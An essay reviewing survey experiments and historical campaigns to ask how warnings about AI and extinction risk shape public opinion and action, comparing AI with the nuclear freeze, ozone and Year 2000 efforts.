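What a message says about AI seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 815 Americans answered questions about AI, read several pages of articles and answered again. Four groups read neutral articles, some of which described language models as "thinking" and "making decisions" and others of which avoided such words. The choice of words made little or no difference to people's opinions.

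A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. But the articles did not clearly change their opinions on whether humans could lose control of AI, and hardly affected their expectations about AI replacing human workers. People can apparently become gloomier about AI in general without becoming more convinced of the particular danger they have just read about. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a small change, but they also asked different questions about testing and still found a change.

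Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a comparison group read no headlines.

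Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and a third experiment with 4,800 people did not reproduce it. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than an existential catastrophe.

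This is good evidence that one person can worry about both. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it does not show whether a parliament, newspaper or research funder can attend to both. A legislator has to choose which bill to debate first, while a survey participant can call everything important.

### What people count when they imagine extinction

Extinction would kill everyone alive, and it would also mean that nobody lived afterwards. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how much people think about this lost future. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes:

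- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked A as the best outcome and C as the worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, A to B or B to C. With 8 billion people alive, B has 6.4 billion more deaths than A, and C has 1.6 billion more than B. Someone who counts only these deaths should therefore say that the difference between A and B is greater.

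But humanity could recover from B and not from C. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10 million billion human lives, more than a million for every person now alive. Someone who counts those lives should think the difference between B and C is far greater, and so regard extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit thought this, but expected most people to disagree.

He was right about most people. The researchers then changed the question in several ways, using a different group of participants for each version. The table shows how many of the people with the usual ranking thought the difference between B and C was greater.

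| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future. Their results for zebras support this, since people presumably feel less for each dead zebra and so find it easier to think about the species.

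The reminder was also an assurance that humanity could recover from B and go on to a long future, which some participants may have doubted. Even so, it persuaded no more than half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans. Clear majorities saw extinction as uniquely bad only when they read that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression.

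People's opinion of the future affects how bad they think it would be to lose it. This could make it harder to warn people about AI by describing the wonders that a safe superintelligence would bring, because many Americans dislike the world without work that AI companies promise. A long and recognisably human future may seem more worth protecting.

Of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this belief may motivate people to work on the problem. Joining such a movement could also lead people to the belief, since those who join read a lot of Parfit and Bostrom.

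### Belief without priority

Even people who think extinction would be terrible may prefer to spend money on healthcare. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans, when asked about extinction alone, agreed that reducing its risk should be society's highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

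The median American respondent put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 percent. But they thought the chance would have to be 30 or 40 percent before preventing extinction became the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the probability at which people would make the risk of human extinction the top priority. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to imagine a risk that could kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that could kill everyone in the world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, presumably because it made people notice how much worse extinction would be.

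Yet these people gave preventing extinction hardly any more priority than the others did when they had to divide limited resources between it and problems such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other problem) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), people who had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the rest averaged 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

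In another experiment, people took a 10-to-15-minute lesson, with practice questions, on multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by the harm it would do. They prioritized extinction as much as people who had not taken the lesson did. Their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5 percent instead of 12, perhaps because the lesson made them more careful with probabilities.

Menon and Zhang's participants reacted similarly to forecasts about AI and jobs, which made them more worried but did not change which policies they wanted. People may not set priorities by calculation. Many feel a stronger duty to someone who is ill today than to someone who might never be born, and teaching them the arithmetic will not change that. They may also doubt that spending more would help. In one of the surveys, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but Coleman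 and colleagues did not ask by how much. Someone who expects a billion dollars to barely reduce that risk has a good reason to give the money to schools instead.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Climate researchers have tested messages about the future on far more people and measured effort as well as opinions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant completed one of eleven short exercises or, for comparison, read a literary passage.

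Participants then answered questions about climate change and decided whether to do a dull task that would get real trees planted. The task was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each completed page, up to eight.

| What the researchers measured | Most effective exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points out of 100 |
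| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share information online | Reading a "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% more sharing |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

The gloomy message was by far the best at getting people to share information, but people who read it planted fewer trees. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. The letter and the exercise that made climate change feel closer reduced tree planting too.

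Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. This would fit Witte's theory that frightened people need to believe they can do something useful. But the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience instead. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, though some negative effects remained. More than half of the comparison group also completed all eight pages, so no exercise could have made those people do more.

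The measured changes in belief and policy support were small partly because most people already agreed. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100, and support for the policies averaged 72. Concern about AI is also widespread, so another warning may have a similarly small effect on it.

A later American experiment had more encouraging results, but it measured only intentions. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 people who already believed in climate change. Six of the exercises made people more likely to say they would do things such as drive less, donate or contact a politician, and all six involved thinking about the future. In the most effective one, participants imagined themselves living through a bad future that people could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child they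 knew, to be delivered in 2050, was almost as effective.

Sinclair and colleagues found that telling people how much various actions reduce emissions convinced them that the actions worked, but did not make them intend to do more. People who imagined themselves in a bad future did intend to do more, even though the actions seemed no more effective to them. The researchers conclude that changing people's beliefs about whether an action works may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate them. They also found no sign that their future-thinking exercises worked by making climate change feel closer. Several of the exercises instead made people angry or more confident in their own abilities.

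Few of the people willing to sign petitions about AI and automation actually did, so good intentions are a weak substitute for action. Still, the letter did well in both climate experiments, and researchers could easily adapt it to AI by asking participants to write to a child about what they did in the 2020s to make AI turn out well. Participants would then need a real chance to act, ideally a few days later, when the immediate effect of the writing had faded.

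### How long the effects last

Most studies of climate messages measure their effects immediately, and a growing number suggest that these effects fade quickly, according to *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*. Repeating the messages may make the effects last longer. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, researchers tracked the effects of three sets of climate change advertisements for up to 229 days after each campaign began. Two sets still had clear effects at the end.

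In one case, people in the advertising group were 2.25 times as likely as others to hold an accurate belief about the speed of climate change. The underlying statistics suggest that this is a ratio of odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If half of the others held the belief, about 69 percent of the advertising group did. The count of days also starts at the campaign's launch, so some people may have seen the advertisements much more recently.

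A six-week course for students in the Netherlands tried to change behaviour as well as beliefs. Students attended three-hour classes, met climate activists, studied successful campaigns and planned their own. They reported every evening what they had done about climate change for two weeks before the course, for two weeks after it, and for another two weeks three months later. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these students with 27 who did not take the course.

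Immediately after the course, the students who took it were doing more activism, lobbying institutions more and taking part in more civic campaigns than the comparison group. Three months later, these differences had disappeared, but the students still felt more strongly about climate change and were still more confident that groups like theirs could achieve something.

Some of the decline may be because the last surveys fell in the summer holidays. Students also said they lost momentum when the group broke up, which is plausible because people often keep going to meetings partly to see the others.

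The course may well have worked for a few weeks, but the study is weak evidence that teaching turns worried people into lasting campaigners. Castiglione and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random, and they excluded 29 who attended fewer than three classes, so the 31 who remained were probably the keenest. Their combined score for all four kinds of collective action also did not clearly increase.

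### Speaking for people not yet born

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed a method called Future Design to represent future generations in meetings. Some participants imagine that they live decades from now and argue for what they would want people to have done today. In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used the method to plan for 2060. Some groups of residents spoke for themselves, and others spoke for the people of 2060. The groups speaking for the future gave more priority to measures that would take a long time but benefit later residents.

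*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which some participants represent future generations. In the best known, each group of three people represented a generation and had ten minutes to choose between two options. The selfish option paid the group more but left less for later groups, while the sustainable option paid less but did not reduce what was left for them. Only 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 percent of groups in which one member had the job of representing future generations.

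A single representative can't outvote the other two people in a group, so the representatives must have persuaded them or made them uncomfortable about being selfish. Recordings of the discussions showed that groups were also held back by the fear that later generations would choose the selfish option and waste their sacrifice. AI companies have a similar fear about their rivals, but they can talk to those rivals and inspect them, which is impossible with people who don't exist yet.

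The method doesn't always work. In Bangladesh it had a considerable effect in rural areas but little in cities. In another study, imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to groups working on air pollution or climate change.

Kuo and colleagues ran a survey experiment in Taiwan at the end of 2021, with 950 valid responses. Half of the participants answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and took on the role of someone from those generations. Everyone then compared four possible carbon taxes with the existing system of subsidies for renewable energy. Imagining the future increased the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 percent. It is encouraging that such a short exercise increased support for a policy that costs people money, but nobody in the survey had to pay the tax.

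A few countries have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission for them in 2001 but let it lapse five years later, and Hungary merged its ombudsman for future generations into a larger office in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long term. Such offices can keep raising the subject after public interest fades, but future generations can't vote to protect the offices.

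### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, gives them time to question experts and asks them for recommendations. Unlike people answering an opinion poll, the members learn about the subject before they answer, and they have to agree on something definite. They also have less reason than voters to leave the thinking to others, since each is one of perhaps a hundred people instead of one of millions.

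Citizens' assemblies have been willing to recommend sacrifices for the future. In Ireland in 2017, after hearing from experts over two weekends, 80 percent of the members of a national citizens' assembly said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. Their answers were more considered than most poll responses. But an assembly can't make a government adopt its proposals. France's 150-member climate convention produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened many others.

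Citizens have also deliberated about AI. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions, even if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI.

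The British juries showed that ordinary people can master a technical trade-off and give different answers for different cases. But they considered decisions that AI could soon make in hospitals and offices, and superintelligence is much harder to deliberate about. Members of an assembly on superintelligence would hear from experts who disagree about whether it is possible, when it might arrive and what it would do, and the organisers could influence the result by choosing the speakers. To limit this, organisers could run several assemblies at once with different speakers and see whether they reach similar conclusions. They could also compare the members with randomly chosen people who had not taken part, and question both groups again a year later.

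### Three campaigns against distant dangers

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the proposal without knowing anything about missiles, and a town meeting could vote on it. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated for it in New York, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum.

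The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze in May 1983, but the Senate did not. President Reagan opposed the idea, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped building nuclear weapons. But in 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to this agreement.

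Fewer people marched to protect the ozone layer, but that campaign had better results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

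Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They later strengthened it until it banned almost all these gases, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The year 2000 fault came from programs that stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 2000 would look like 1900. Programmers had known about it for decades, but most assumed that somebody would replace the programs in time. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted that he had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved. Programmers made most of the repairs in the last few years before the deadline. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at roughly $300 billion.

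The Year 2000 software faults were real. In England, an unrepaired program miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. They pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had spent far less on repairs, also had few problems. Part of the money was probably wasted, but countries that started late could use software that others had already repaired.

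| | Nuclear freeze | Ozone agreement | Year 2000 repair | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite request | Stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | Halve the use of CFCs by 1999 | Correct the dates | Several that compete with one another |
| Visible sign or fixed date | Weapons everyone knew about, but no date | The Antarctic ozone hole | 1 January 2000 | Capable AI systems, but no agreed date |
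| Feasible remedy | Possible if both sides agreed | Substitutes for CFCs | Known but laborious | Partial |
| Result | No freeze, but a missile treaty in 1987 | Use of CFCs almost ended | Few failures | Undecided |

### Which of these AI has

People who worry about AI have made specific but different requests. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until certain conditions are met, employees of AI companies have asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and Amodei wants a slower pace but no pause. A politician who wanted to satisfy all of them would not know which bill to write. By contrast, the freeze campaign united many peace groups behind a one-sentence request, though it failed to persuade the president.

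Superintelligence also has no fixed arrival date. Forecasts differ by decades and keep changing. In the late 1990s, managers repaired their programs for the year 2000 because they could count the months left, and auditors could ask about their progress. Campaigners could create similar deadlines for AI by tying rules to events that everyone can observe, such as a company starting to train a model above a certain size.

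Anyone can see signs of AI's power by using a chatbot, but people disagree about what those signs mean. The ozone hole was more persuasive because scientists could measure it and show it on a map, and its connection to skin cancer was obvious.

The remedy is the hardest part. Companies can test their models and protect them from theft, but nobody has a proven way to control a superintelligence, and governments have not yet set up the inspections that a joint slowdown would need. The ozone case offers some hope. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few companies now make the most advanced chips, so governments could regulate a few producers instead of millions of users.

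But the incentives to protect the ozone layer were much better. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend, even if no other country helped. The country was therefore in a very different position from an AI company that expects to lose by holding back alone. Similarly, most organisations that repaired their computers before 2000 protected themselves, whatever their competitors did.

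### Campaigns that had the same advantages and failed

We can't learn what makes a campaign succeed from three well-known cases, especially if we remember two of them because they succeeded. We also need to look at failures. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The request was definite and had a fixed date, but the United States never ratified the protocol, developing countries had no targets, and by 2012 the world was emitting about 50 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1990.

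Picturing a disaster vividly is not enough to make people prepare for it either. In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana spent several days rehearsing their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, many of the plans from that exercise were still unfinished, and more than a thousand people died.

Studying only successful campaigns can make a definite request seem more reliable than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 campaigns against distant dangers succeed, and that nine of those ten had a definite request. If 54 of the 90 failed campaigns had one too, then only nine of the 63 campaigns with a definite request succeeded, or 14 percent, compared with one of the 37 without one, or 3 percent. A definite request would be well worth having, but most campaigns that had one would still fail.

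People may also judge a remedy differently once they know the outcome. Substitutes for CFCs look like an obvious solution now, but in the 1970s manufacturers warned that giving up the gases would be extremely costly. They put much more effort into finding substitutes once they expected governments to restrict CFCs. A historian ranking dangers in 1975 by how easy they were to fix might have listed ozone depletion among the hardest.
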